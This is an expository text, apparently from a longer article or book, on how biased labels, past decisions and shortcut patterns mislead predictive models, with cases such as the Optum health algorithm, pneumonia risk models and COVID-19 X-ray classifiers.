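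Doctors, who made the final decision about many patients, corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if patients with similar scores had been selected at random. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

### What followed the study

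When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They kept the same patients, inputs and training process, so they had changed only what Guerdan and colleagues call the measurement step.

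The paper did not name the manufacturer, but a news report in the AI Incident Database identified it as Optum. Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". According to Government Technology, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group about the product, Impact Pro, on 25 October 2019. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported that the regulators wanted Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study. The researchers achieved the 84 per cent improvement in an experiment and hoped to build it into a future version, so the figure does not measure how much bias remained in the product hospitals used.

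Researchers have since returned to the case, partly because Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic version of their data. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) describes two simple models that used the original study's inputs and differed only in their label. Predicting the number of chronic conditions instead of cost reduced the gap by about 0.47 conditions (uncertainty interval 0.35 to 0.58), a large change in a population that averaged 1.35 conditions per person.

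### How extra inputs can make predictions worse

When the label is biased, giving a model more information can make it worse at predicting the outcome that matters. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows when this happens. The result holds even with unlimited data, so it is separate from the difficulty of fitting a model with thousands of inputs to a small sample.

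Let f(X) be the average label for cases with inputs X, and let g(X, Z) be the average label once the model also has the extra input Z. The change in squared error against the target is

E[(g − Y*)²] − E[(f − Y*)²] = E[Var(g | X)] − 2E[Cov(g, Y* | X)].

The variance term measures how far the extra input spreads the predictions for cases that the simpler model treats alike. The covariance term is positive if this moves predictions in the same direction as the target, and negative if it moves them in the opposite direction. When the label is the target, the covariance equals the variance, so the expression is negative or zero and the extra input can't make the predictions worse. The same is true if the label differs from the target only by independent random noise.

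If the covariance is zero or negative and the extra input changes any predictions, the larger model must be worse. In the simplest example, among cases that are otherwise alike, the input is positively related to the label but negatively related to the target, or vice versa.

Suppose a court wants to know which of 200 people will reoffend. All have the same number of previous arrests, but half live in a heavily policed neighbourhood and half in a lightly policed one. Police catch 80 per cent of reoffenders in the first neighbourhood and 40 per cent in the second, and they never arrest anyone who has not offended. Residents of the heavily policed neighbourhood probably committed fewer offences for the same record, so suppose fewer of them will reoffend.

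| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Reoffend | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Arrested again | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Prediction without neighbourhood | 0.20 | 0.20 | |
| Prediction with neighbourhood | 0.24 | 0.16 | |
| Squared error against arrest, without | 0.184 | 0.136 | 0.160 |
| Squared error against arrest, with | 0.182 | 0.134 | 0.158 |
| Squared error against reoffending, without | 0.220 | 0.280 | 0.250 |
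| Squared error against reoffending, with | 0.214 | 0.298 | 0.256 |

Adding the neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of reoffending. It also reverses the correct ranking, so a judge who used the larger model to detain the half it ranks as riskier would detain 30 future reoffenders and release 40.

An extra input can make a model worse even when the label and the target differ in the same direction. With a yes-or-no input and otherwise identical cases, the formula implies that this happens whenever the difference in the target is less than half the difference in the label. Here the arrest rates differ by 8 percentage points, so including the neighbourhood would improve the model only if reoffending were more than 4 points higher in the heavily policed area.

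A developer can calculate the relationship between the input and the label, but usually has to make an assumption about the relationship between the input and the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show how much this assumption matters, using data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They compared two models that predicted re-arrest. One used a person's age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the latest arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since the records didn't include actual offending, the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions. The model without location had the higher AUROC when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend again than others of the same age and arrest record. When they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to offend again,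 the model with location had the higher AUROC. It isn't possible to tell from the arrest data alone which assumption is right.

For the health algorithm, the released data do contain a measure of illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future costs, one with all 150 available inputs and one with 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. Past costs help to predict future costs partly because they reflect how easily a patient can get care. The researchers then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic conditions the following year. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model selected more of these patients and more Black patients. Because the comparison removed 22 inputs together, it doesn't identify which of them made the larger model perform worse.

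Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, examined one of those inputs, race, using the same synthetic data. When their cost model left out race, Black patients again had lower costs and more chronic conditions than other patients with the same score. Adding race removed the difference in costs at the 55th percentile, the threshold for referral to a doctor, but increased the difference in illness. Among patients with similar records, being Black is associated with lower spending and worse health, so adding race lowered the scores of Black patients, who were already sicker than their scores suggested.

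Adding race would have helped in the pulse oximeter example because the errors were in the inputs and the labels were sound. Whether a model should include group identity as an input therefore depends partly on how well the label measures the target for that group.

### Arrests, benefit claims and knee pain

Arrest is a poor record of offending if police are more likely to arrest some offenders than others. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a Seattle study which found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did. Another study used mobile phone movements to measure speeding, and found that the number of tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after adjusting for how fast people drove. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) cites Fogliato and colleagues (2021),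 who studied race and the likelihood of arrest for violent crimes, and questioned whether arrest is a valid label for offending because its validity differs by race.

The effect on a risk score can be large. Suppose police arrest half of the reoffenders in one group and a quarter in another, and arrest nobody else. If the score correctly gives one person from each group a 10 per cent risk of arrest, the first person's risk of reoffending is 20 per cent and the second's is 40 per cent. The score would still look well calibrated for both groups if it were tested against further arrests.

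The UK Department for Work and Pensions used an algorithm to look for benefit fraud. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so according to Coston the department's label was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, including an honest mistake. Suppose that among 100 claims from people with complicated circumstances, 4 are fraudulent and 16 contain honest mistakes, while among 100 simpler claims, 6 are fraudulent and 4 contain honest mistakes. A model that predicts inaccuracy will rate the complicated claims as twice as risky, at 20 per cent against 10, although fewer of them are fraudulent.

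Independent investigations later found that the department's algorithm made systematically more errors for some groups than for others, including groups defined by age and disability. A label that includes honest mistakes could have contributed, but so could poor inputs or the way the department chose past claims to investigate. The finding does not separate these causes.

Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict how much knee pain patients reported, instead of the grades that radiologists gave to their images. A radiologist's grade reflects only the kinds of damage that the grading scale covers, so if other features of the knee also cause pain, a model trained on the grades isn't trained to detect them. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite the study among the evidence that training on the true label can reduce racial inequities.

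Reported pain is also an imperfect label, because stress or other health problems may affect it and people may use a pain scale differently. A model given only the image can't learn about those influences unless the image contains clues to them. The radiologist's grade might still be the better label for a surgeon who wants to know about damage to one part of the joint.

### Is every label a proxy?

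No label records "health" directly, but some labels are better than others. Even a count of chronic conditions depends on diagnosis and treats very different illnesses as equal. In the health study, the Black share of the highest-risk group ranged from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent, depending on which of three reasonable labels was used.

When the target helps cause the label, as illness helps cause spending, Mhasawade and colleagues call a proxy label unbiased if it is unrelated to group membership among people with the same value of the target. Spending is biased by this definition, because it differs between equally ill Black and White patients. An unbiased label may be safer than a more precise but biased one.

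Applying the condition requires some measure of the target, and Mhasawade and colleagues acknowledge that they need at least one unbiased proxy, for which they use chronic conditions. If doctors diagnose Black patients less often, this proxy is biased too, although the blood tests in the original study suggest that it is much less biased than cost. A label that satisfies the condition could also still measure the wrong thing for everybody, because the condition concerns differences between groups.

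Another defence is that cost is a legitimate target. It is for an insurer planning next year's budget, and the algorithm's cost predictions were well calibrated. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice even for the care programme, since one of the programme's aims was to save money. Predicting cost was also standard practice, and a Society of Actuaries review judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they did it. Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost is available in many datasets and needs no cleaning (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*).

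This defence works only if the label matches what the algorithm is used for. Care programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase some other costs, such as primary care. A health system that wanted only to save money would therefore do better to predict avoidable costs. In the table above, the model trained on avoidable costs captured more of them than the model trained on total costs, and it also selected more Black patients and captured more chronic illness. Even the model trained on chronic conditions captured 18.2 per cent of avoidable costs, almost as much as the total-cost model's 18.7 per cent.

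The same reasoning applies to a model that predicts which benefit claims are inaccurate. Inaccuracy is close to the target if officials want to find and correct wrong payments, but it is a misleading label if they treat a high score as evidence of dishonesty. The model and its measured accuracy would be the same in both cases, so whether the label is valid depends on how officials use the prediction.

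### When a better label helps

Replacing the label works well when people can say what they want to know and a record closer to it already exists. The hospital had diagnoses and laboratory results for the same patients, so Obermeyer and colleagues could train the same kind of model to predict health. They still needed medical knowledge to decide which records to use and how to combine them. Choosing between labels may not require many cases. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions using 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of those in the released data, and reports that this was enough to identify the label with the least bias.

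If a better label is too expensive to collect for everyone, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting it for a smaller group. Even if that group is too small to train a model, it can show which inputs help to predict the target. A benefits agency could ask experienced investigators to examine a random sample of inaccurate claims and judge which were deliberately inaccurate. Their judgements would sometimes be wrong, but they would at least be attempts to identify fraud.

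For some targets, no available record is good enough. Crimes that nobody reports don't appear in police data, and adding convictions would not help, because they also begin with a report or an arrest. Developers can at most repeat the analysis under different assumptions about unrecorded offending, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did, and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, they should describe the score as a prediction of arrest, and a court has to decide whether a predicted arrest is a proper basis for detaining someone.

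Even the improved health label may not identify the patients who would benefit most from the programme, who are the ones it is meant for. Health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs, but a very ill patient may gain less from extra appointments than one who is less ill. Checking this assumption requires comparing each patient's health with and without the programme, and a patient's records can show only one of the two.

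## What goes wrong when past decisions shaped the outcomes in the data?

A hospital's records show how patients fared under the care they received. A model that learns from those records predicts outcomes under that care, so its predictions can mislead people who use them to change the care.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, and on one dataset a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method, which produced readable rules, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals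 usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and according to Caruana and colleagues, the treatment worked so well that it brought their death rate below the average.

This explanation is plausible, but the inputs that Caruana and colleagues list can't confirm it because they don't include treatment. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If asthmatic patients arrive at an earlier stage of the illness, they would keep part of their advantage under ordinary care but lose the part that comes from intensive care.

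The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They could have corrected it, but they had no way to look for similar patterns, so they chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma by hand. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more readable model on records of 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 per cent had died. The model had an AUROC of 0.857 and again associated asthma with lower risk. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, two patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

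Suppose that 100 of a hospital's 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma. Under ordinary care, 20 per cent of asthmatic patients and 10 per cent of other patients die. Under intensive care, 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die. The hospital sends every asthmatic patient to intensive care and gives everyone else ordinary care, so 5 asthmatic patients and 90 others die. A model that predicts a 5 per cent risk of death for asthmatic patients and 10 per cent for the others is perfectly calibrated, and will also appear so on a test set from the same hospital. But if the hospital then uses the model to move the patients with the lowest predicted risk to ordinary care, it will move the asthmatic patients, and 20 of them will die instead of 5.

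### The outcome under a stated decision

Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes, which are the outcomes a case would have under each possible decision. Let D be 1 if a patient receives intensive care and 0 if the patient receives ordinary care. Y(1) is the patient's outcome with intensive care and Y(0) the outcome with ordinary care. The recorded label is

Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0).

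Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. The other is counterfactual, meaning that it would have happened under the decision that nobody took.

A hospital deciding whether ordinary care is safe needs to know Y(0), so Y(0) is its target, Y*. For asthmatic patients, the best predictor of this target, m*, is 0.20, but training moves the model towards the average label, m, which is 0.05. If the hospital is instead short of intensive-care beds, it needs to know how much each patient would gain from one, so its target is Y(0) − Y(1). The average gain for asthmatic patients is 15 percentage points. The records don't show the gain for the other patients, because none of them received intensive care.

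Tal calls this mismatch between the target as decision-makers define it and as the labels represent it target specification bias. It can arise even when the labels are accurate. The hospital counted its deaths correctly, and death is the right kind of outcome, so the label is not a proxy in the way that cost is a proxy for illness. Tal therefore argues that perfect labels would not remove the bias, because they would still record what happened under the care that patients received. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues in which one considers what concerns would remain if a model could predict its label without error. Here, such a model would predict exactly which patients would die under the hospital's current practices, and asthmatic patients would still look safer on average.

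Tal defines the doctors' target as the risk of death if all patients received the same quality of care. This definition doesn't specify the care, which can affect which patients are at greater risk. Suppose intensive care would lower the death rate from 20 to 5 per cent for asthmatic patients and from 10 to 7 per cent for other patients. Asthmatic patients are then at greater risk than others if everyone receives ordinary care, but at lower risk if everyone receives intensive care. Tal accepts that doctors may need a separate prediction for each treatment they are considering. The target is clearer when defined as the outcome under a specified decision.

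As with the cost label, the right target depends on how people use the prediction. A hospital that wants to forecast next month's deaths, and does not plan to change care, should use 5 per cent for asthmatic patients. Tal's argument applies when the prediction will influence care.

This definition of the target also helps in judging possible repairs. Removing asthma from the invented model's inputs would give every patient a predicted risk of 9.5 per cent, still less than half the asthmatic patients' risk under ordinary care. In a real model, related inputs such as wheezing could bring back part of the pattern. Raising the weight on asthma by hand moves the predicted risk in the right direction, but someone needs other evidence to know how far to raise it.

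### How decisions distort the labels

Guerdan and colleagues distinguish four problems that arise when a decision affects the outcome or whether anyone records it.

Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for cases where an earlier decision made them observable. For example, a court can find out whether a defendant commits a new offence while on bail only if a judge grants bail, so detained defendants have no label.

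Intervention effects occur when the decision changes the outcome, as intensive care did. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps child-welfare staff in a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. Its developers wanted to estimate a child's risk before the county steps in. But if the county helped a family and the child stayed safe, the recorded outcome is the same as for a family that never needed help. Guerdan and colleagues cite work by Coston and colleagues showing that models trained in the ordinary way underestimate risk for the high-risk people who would benefit most from an intervention.

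Selection bias arises when past decisions depended on the characteristics of the cases, leaving few labelled examples of some kinds. Suppose a lender approved 90 per cent of 1,000 salaried applicants and 5 per cent of 1,000 self-employed ones. It has repayment histories for 900 salaried people and 50 self-employed people, so its model will be less reliable for the self-employed even if every history is correct.

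Confounding occurs when something missing from the model's inputs influenced both the decision and the outcome. A social worker who takes a call about a child may hear details that never reach the model, and may order an investigation because of them. Among families with identical records, the children in the investigated families would then have been in more danger from the start, so a naive comparison could suggest that investigations harm children.

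These problems often occur together. Suppose 200 defendants have identical criminal records, but judges can also see whether each one has family support. Judges release most of those who have it and few of those who don't.

| | Family support | No family support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Would be re-arrested if released | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Released | 90 | 30 | 120 |
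| Released and re-arrested | 9 | 12 | 21 |

A model that receives only the criminal record will learn a risk of 21/120, or 17.5 per cent. If judges released all 200 defendants, 25 per cent would be re-arrested, including 36 per cent of the 80 whom they actually detained. A held-out test set will support the 17.5 per cent figure because it also contains only people whom judges released.

### Estimating outcomes that nobody recorded

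If the court's files include family support, weighting can correct the estimate. Each released defendant counts as 1 divided by their group's chance of release. Judges released 90 per cent of defendants with family support, so the 9 re-arrests in that group count as 9/0.9, or 10. They released 30 per cent of the others, so the 12 re-arrests in that group count as 12/0.3, or 40. The total is 50 re-arrests among 200 defendants, which gives the correct rate of 25 per cent.

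Weighting requires that the files contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If nobody had recorded family support, every released defendant would have the same weight and the estimate would go back to 17.5 per cent. It also requires that every kind of case had some chance of receiving the decision in question. No asthmatic patient in the invented hospital received ordinary care, so weighting can't estimate how asthmatic patients would have fared under it. When the chance is small, a few cases have very large weights, which makes the estimate unstable.

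Counterfactual prediction, which Coston and colleagues developed for risk scores, trains a model to estimate the outcome under a stated decision. In the bail example, developers would first use the released defendants to estimate the risk for each combination of criminal record and family support, which gives 10 and 40 per cent. They would then average these figures over all 200 defendants, including those detained, to get 25 per cent for anyone with that criminal record. The finished model needs only the record, which is useful when developers have information that the model may not use later, such as race or gender where the law forbids it.

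The assumptions are essentially the same as for weighting, but a violation can be harder to notice. If no asthmatic patients received ordinary care, there are none to weight, but a prediction model will still estimate their outcomes under ordinary care by extrapolating from other patients.

When the files are incomplete, differences between decision-makers can help evaluate a model. In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method that relies on some judges releasing more people than others. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 90 are re-arrested, and the lenient judge releases 900. An evaluator uses the model to rank the lenient judge's 900 by predicted risk and removes the 300 with the highest risk. The outcomes of the remaining 600 are all known. If 72 of them were re-arrested, the model did better than the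 strict judge at the same release rate.

This comparison needs judges with different release rates but similar caseloads, which random assignment provides. It also leaves out the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained. If the model would have released many of them, its result may be too favourable. The method evaluates a model without supplying the missing labels, so it can't help train a model on defendants whom every judge detains.

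Random exploration supplies some of those labels. A lender could approve one in 20 of the applicants it would normally refuse, choosing them by lottery. From 1,000 refusals it would get 50 loans, and if 10 borrowers defaulted, it could estimate a default rate of 20 per cent among everyone it refuses. The lottery does not depend on anything a loan officer noticed, so it removes the confounding. But 50 loans give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, and the lender has to bear the losses. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to randomise medical care to get better training data. Measuring the 20 per cent death rate in the invented hospital by moving 100 asthmatic patients to ordinary care would cause about 15 extra deaths.

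Guerdan and colleagues describe another option, from De-Arteaga and colleagues. When experts consistently make the same decision, developers use that decision as the label instead of the recorded outcome. Asthmatic patients would then count as high-risk because doctors always sent them to intensive care. This works if the experts are right, but it would also preserve any mistake or prejudice they share. Caruana and colleagues also point out that a similar repair conflates receiving care with dying, so the model's output is no longer a probability of death.

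### Models that change the outcomes they predict

Once people act on a model's predictions, the model helps shape future data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions performative when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. Retraining the model is the usual response to changing data, but it also changes the predictions, which may change the data again.

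R(φ, θ) is the average loss of model θ on the cases that arise while model φ is in use. A model θ is performatively stable if R(θ, θ) ≤ R(θ, θ′) for every model θ′. No other model would have a lower loss on the data that θ helps to produce, so retraining on those data gives the same model. A model θ is performatively optimal if R(θ, θ) ≤ R(θ′, θ′) for every θ′, which compares each model on the data that it would itself produce. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) gives both definitions and notes that an optimal model never has a higher loss than a stable one.

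Suppose an app predicts the journey time on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the prediction is high. If the app predicts θ minutes, the journey takes 45 − 0.5θ minutes. A prediction of 30 is stable because the journey then takes 45 − 15 = 30 minutes. Starting from 40, repeated retraining gives 25, 32.5, 28.75 and 30.6, and converges to 30. If drivers react three times as strongly, so that the journey takes 75 − 1.5θ minutes, 30 is still stable, but retraining no longer converges to it. Starting from 31, the predictions are 28.5, 32.25 and 26.6, moving further from 30 each time.

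Perdomo and colleagues prove general conditions under which retraining converges to a stable model with nearly minimal loss. As in the traffic example, the data must not change too much in response to the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to algorithms that update as new cases arrive. It proves that such an algorithm converges to stability if its average loss approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight.

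A stable model can still be a bad one. Suppose a lender charges higher interest when it predicts a higher risk of default, and the higher payments cause more defaults. If it predicts a default probability of θ for everyone, a share of 0.05 + 0.5θ will default. The stable prediction is 10 per cent, which is perfectly calibrated and has a squared error of 0.09. If the lender predicted zero instead, the prediction would be badly calibrated, but only 5 per cent would default and the squared error would fall to 0.05. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models end up at the highest possible loss.

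Even a performatively optimal model may be bad for people, because the loss measures only prediction error. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients who die after their doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support. If doctors always followed a model's predictions, a model that predicted death for every patient would never be wrong.

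Mistakes of this kind are hard to find. Suppose doctors withdraw life support from 60 patients because a model predicts that they will die, and all 60 do. Every prediction would count as correct, even if 20 of the patients would have recovered with continued treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis from the model. This would reduce the problem, but doctors may have continued treatment because they saw hopeful signs that nobody recorded, which would confound the estimates.

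### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when a model can harm patients and still appear to perform well. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It decides to reserve the therapy for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited.

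With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 | |
| Survivors when everyone receives radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Survivors when the hospital follows the model | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUROC rises because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

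The formal result assumes that the treatment, the outcome and the model's only input are all binary. The hospital treated either everyone or no one before it had the model, and now treats only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients does not change, and neither group is certain to have or to avoid the outcome. Under these conditions, if treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group, the AUROC will stay the same or rise. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model self-fulfilling. It is also harmful if a group loses a treatment that helped it or receives one that makes it worse. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy in earlier tests, so a model that did well in validation can still be both self-fulfilling and harmful.

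Since only one group's treatment changes, a rise in AUROC means either that the group with the better prognosis has improved or that the other group has got worse. Which one it is depends on the earlier policy:

| Treated before the model | Treated with the model | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Better prognosis only | Harmful | Beneficial |
| No one | Better prognosis only | Beneficial | Harmful |
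| Everyone | Worse prognosis only | Beneficial | Harmful |
| No one | Worse prognosis only | Harmful | Beneficial |

A hospital could therefore withdraw a useful model because its AUROC fell. Suppose 20 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment. The hospital starts giving a preventive drug to the high-risk group, and only 12 have one. Using the model prevented 8 heart attacks, but its AUROC dropped from 0.60 to 0.53.

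"Accurate" in the paper's title refers to AUROC, and calibration behaves differently. In the radiotherapy example, the model still predicts 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20 per cent now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment has no effect. The heart-attack model also becomes miscalibrated, because its use saves lives, so checking calibration would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was good.

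Retraining would remove even that warning. A new radiotherapy model would predict 60 and 20 per cent, and the hospital would go on treating only the patients with slow-growing tumours. Next year's data would match the predictions exactly. The model would be well calibrated, have a higher AUROC than the original, and be performatively stable by Perdomo and colleagues' definition. The hospital would still be denying radiotherapy to the patients who benefit from it.

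The evidence consists of proofs and simulations, so it remains unclear how common this is in practice. In the simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Doctors also use some real scores in a similar way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that would probably be futile. This does not show that the score harms anyone, since the treatment may be futile for those patients.

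The result also does not cover hospitals that already varied treatment between patients. In the invented pneumonia hospital, moving asthmatic patients to ordinary care would lower the model's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.45, so monitoring would raise an alarm, but only after the extra deaths.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under each treatment, or the difference treatment makes, and trials to test whether using a model improves patients' outcomes. Developing such models requires either large randomised trials or records that include every important influence on both treatment and outcome. The radiotherapy hospital's records would not be enough, because it had treated everyone and so had no data on survival without the therapy.

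## Can a model score well by learning a different relationship from the one intended?

A model may learn a shortcut even when its labels are right and no earlier decision has distorted them. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the available data but isn't part of the relationship the model's developers intended.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to tell from images whether a skin lesion is cancerous, and half of the lesions in its records are. One of its two scanners leaves a small mark in the corner of each image, and staff mostly use that scanner for lesions that worry them. As a result, classifying marked lesions as cancerous and unmarked ones as harmless is correct in 95 per cent of the training cases, while judging by the lesion's appearance is correct in 85 per cent. A second hospital assigns scanners arbitrarily, so the mark agrees with the diagnosis there only 50 per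 cent of the time, but appearance still agrees in 85 per cent of cases. Suppose also that errors from the two clues are independent.

In the training data, the mark is right and the appearance wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25 per cent of cases. The reverse is true in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25 per cent. When the two clues disagree, the mark is therefore right 77 per cent of the time, so a model that minimises mistakes will always predict from the mark in those cases.

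| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, best model with both clues | 95% | 50% |
| Accuracy, appearance only | 85% | 85% |
| AUROC, best model with both clues | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| AUROC, appearance only | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The model that uses the mark would score better on a test set from the first hospital, and testing on more images from there would only confirm its advantage. At the second hospital, its probabilities are also wrong. It gives a marked but harmless-looking lesion a 77 per cent chance of being cancerous, when the real figure there is 15 per cent. The model has learned its labels perfectly and the labels are correct, so f, m and m* are all equal at the first hospital, but m* is different at the second.

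*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink recorded the doctors' judgement, which may have used information outside the image, so the best predictor for those images had to use the ink. In practice, the model would be helping doctors form that judgement, before anyone had marked the lesion. Using such an input is also a form of leakage.

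### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested how well pneumonia-detection models transfer between hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table gives each network's AUROC on held-out images.

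| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The third network's large improvement, to 0.931, came from telling the hospitals apart. Within each hospital, it ranked patients about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2 per cent of NIH's, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUROC of 0.861 without using any information about the lungs. Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9 per cent of images from these two sources. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to show left and right, and its style differed between hospitals. Cropping out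 the token would not have helped much, because most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew five datasets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. In each dataset, 5 per cent of the patients had pneumonia, and the datasets differed only in how many of those cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
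|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, knowing the hospital didn't help predict pneumonia, and the inside and outside scores nearly matched. Unequal rates raised the inside score by up to 0.16 but did not improve the Indiana score. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. The labels were also not fully consistent, because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. This may have widened the natural difference in rates.

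The problem can arise even when a model is developed and used at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100 per cent accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 against 32.8 per cent). Zech and colleagues only later discovered that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored one department's images with black and white reversed.

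### COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, several teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the collections also separated positive images from negative ones. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, preprint 2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) reproduced this approach with two datasets. The first combined 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites with 112,120 negative images from NIH. In the second, both kinds came from hospitals in the same region of Spain, but still from two separate collections.

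Networks trained on each dataset had an AUROC of about 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from the other. Since 0.5 is chance, the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing when tested on the other dataset.

To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues trained other networks to make negative images look positive. Those networks changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but also the left-right markers and the borders of the images. The researchers then tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50 per cent, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. For the positive image it fell only from nearly 100 to about 99 per cent, so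 other features also mattered. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

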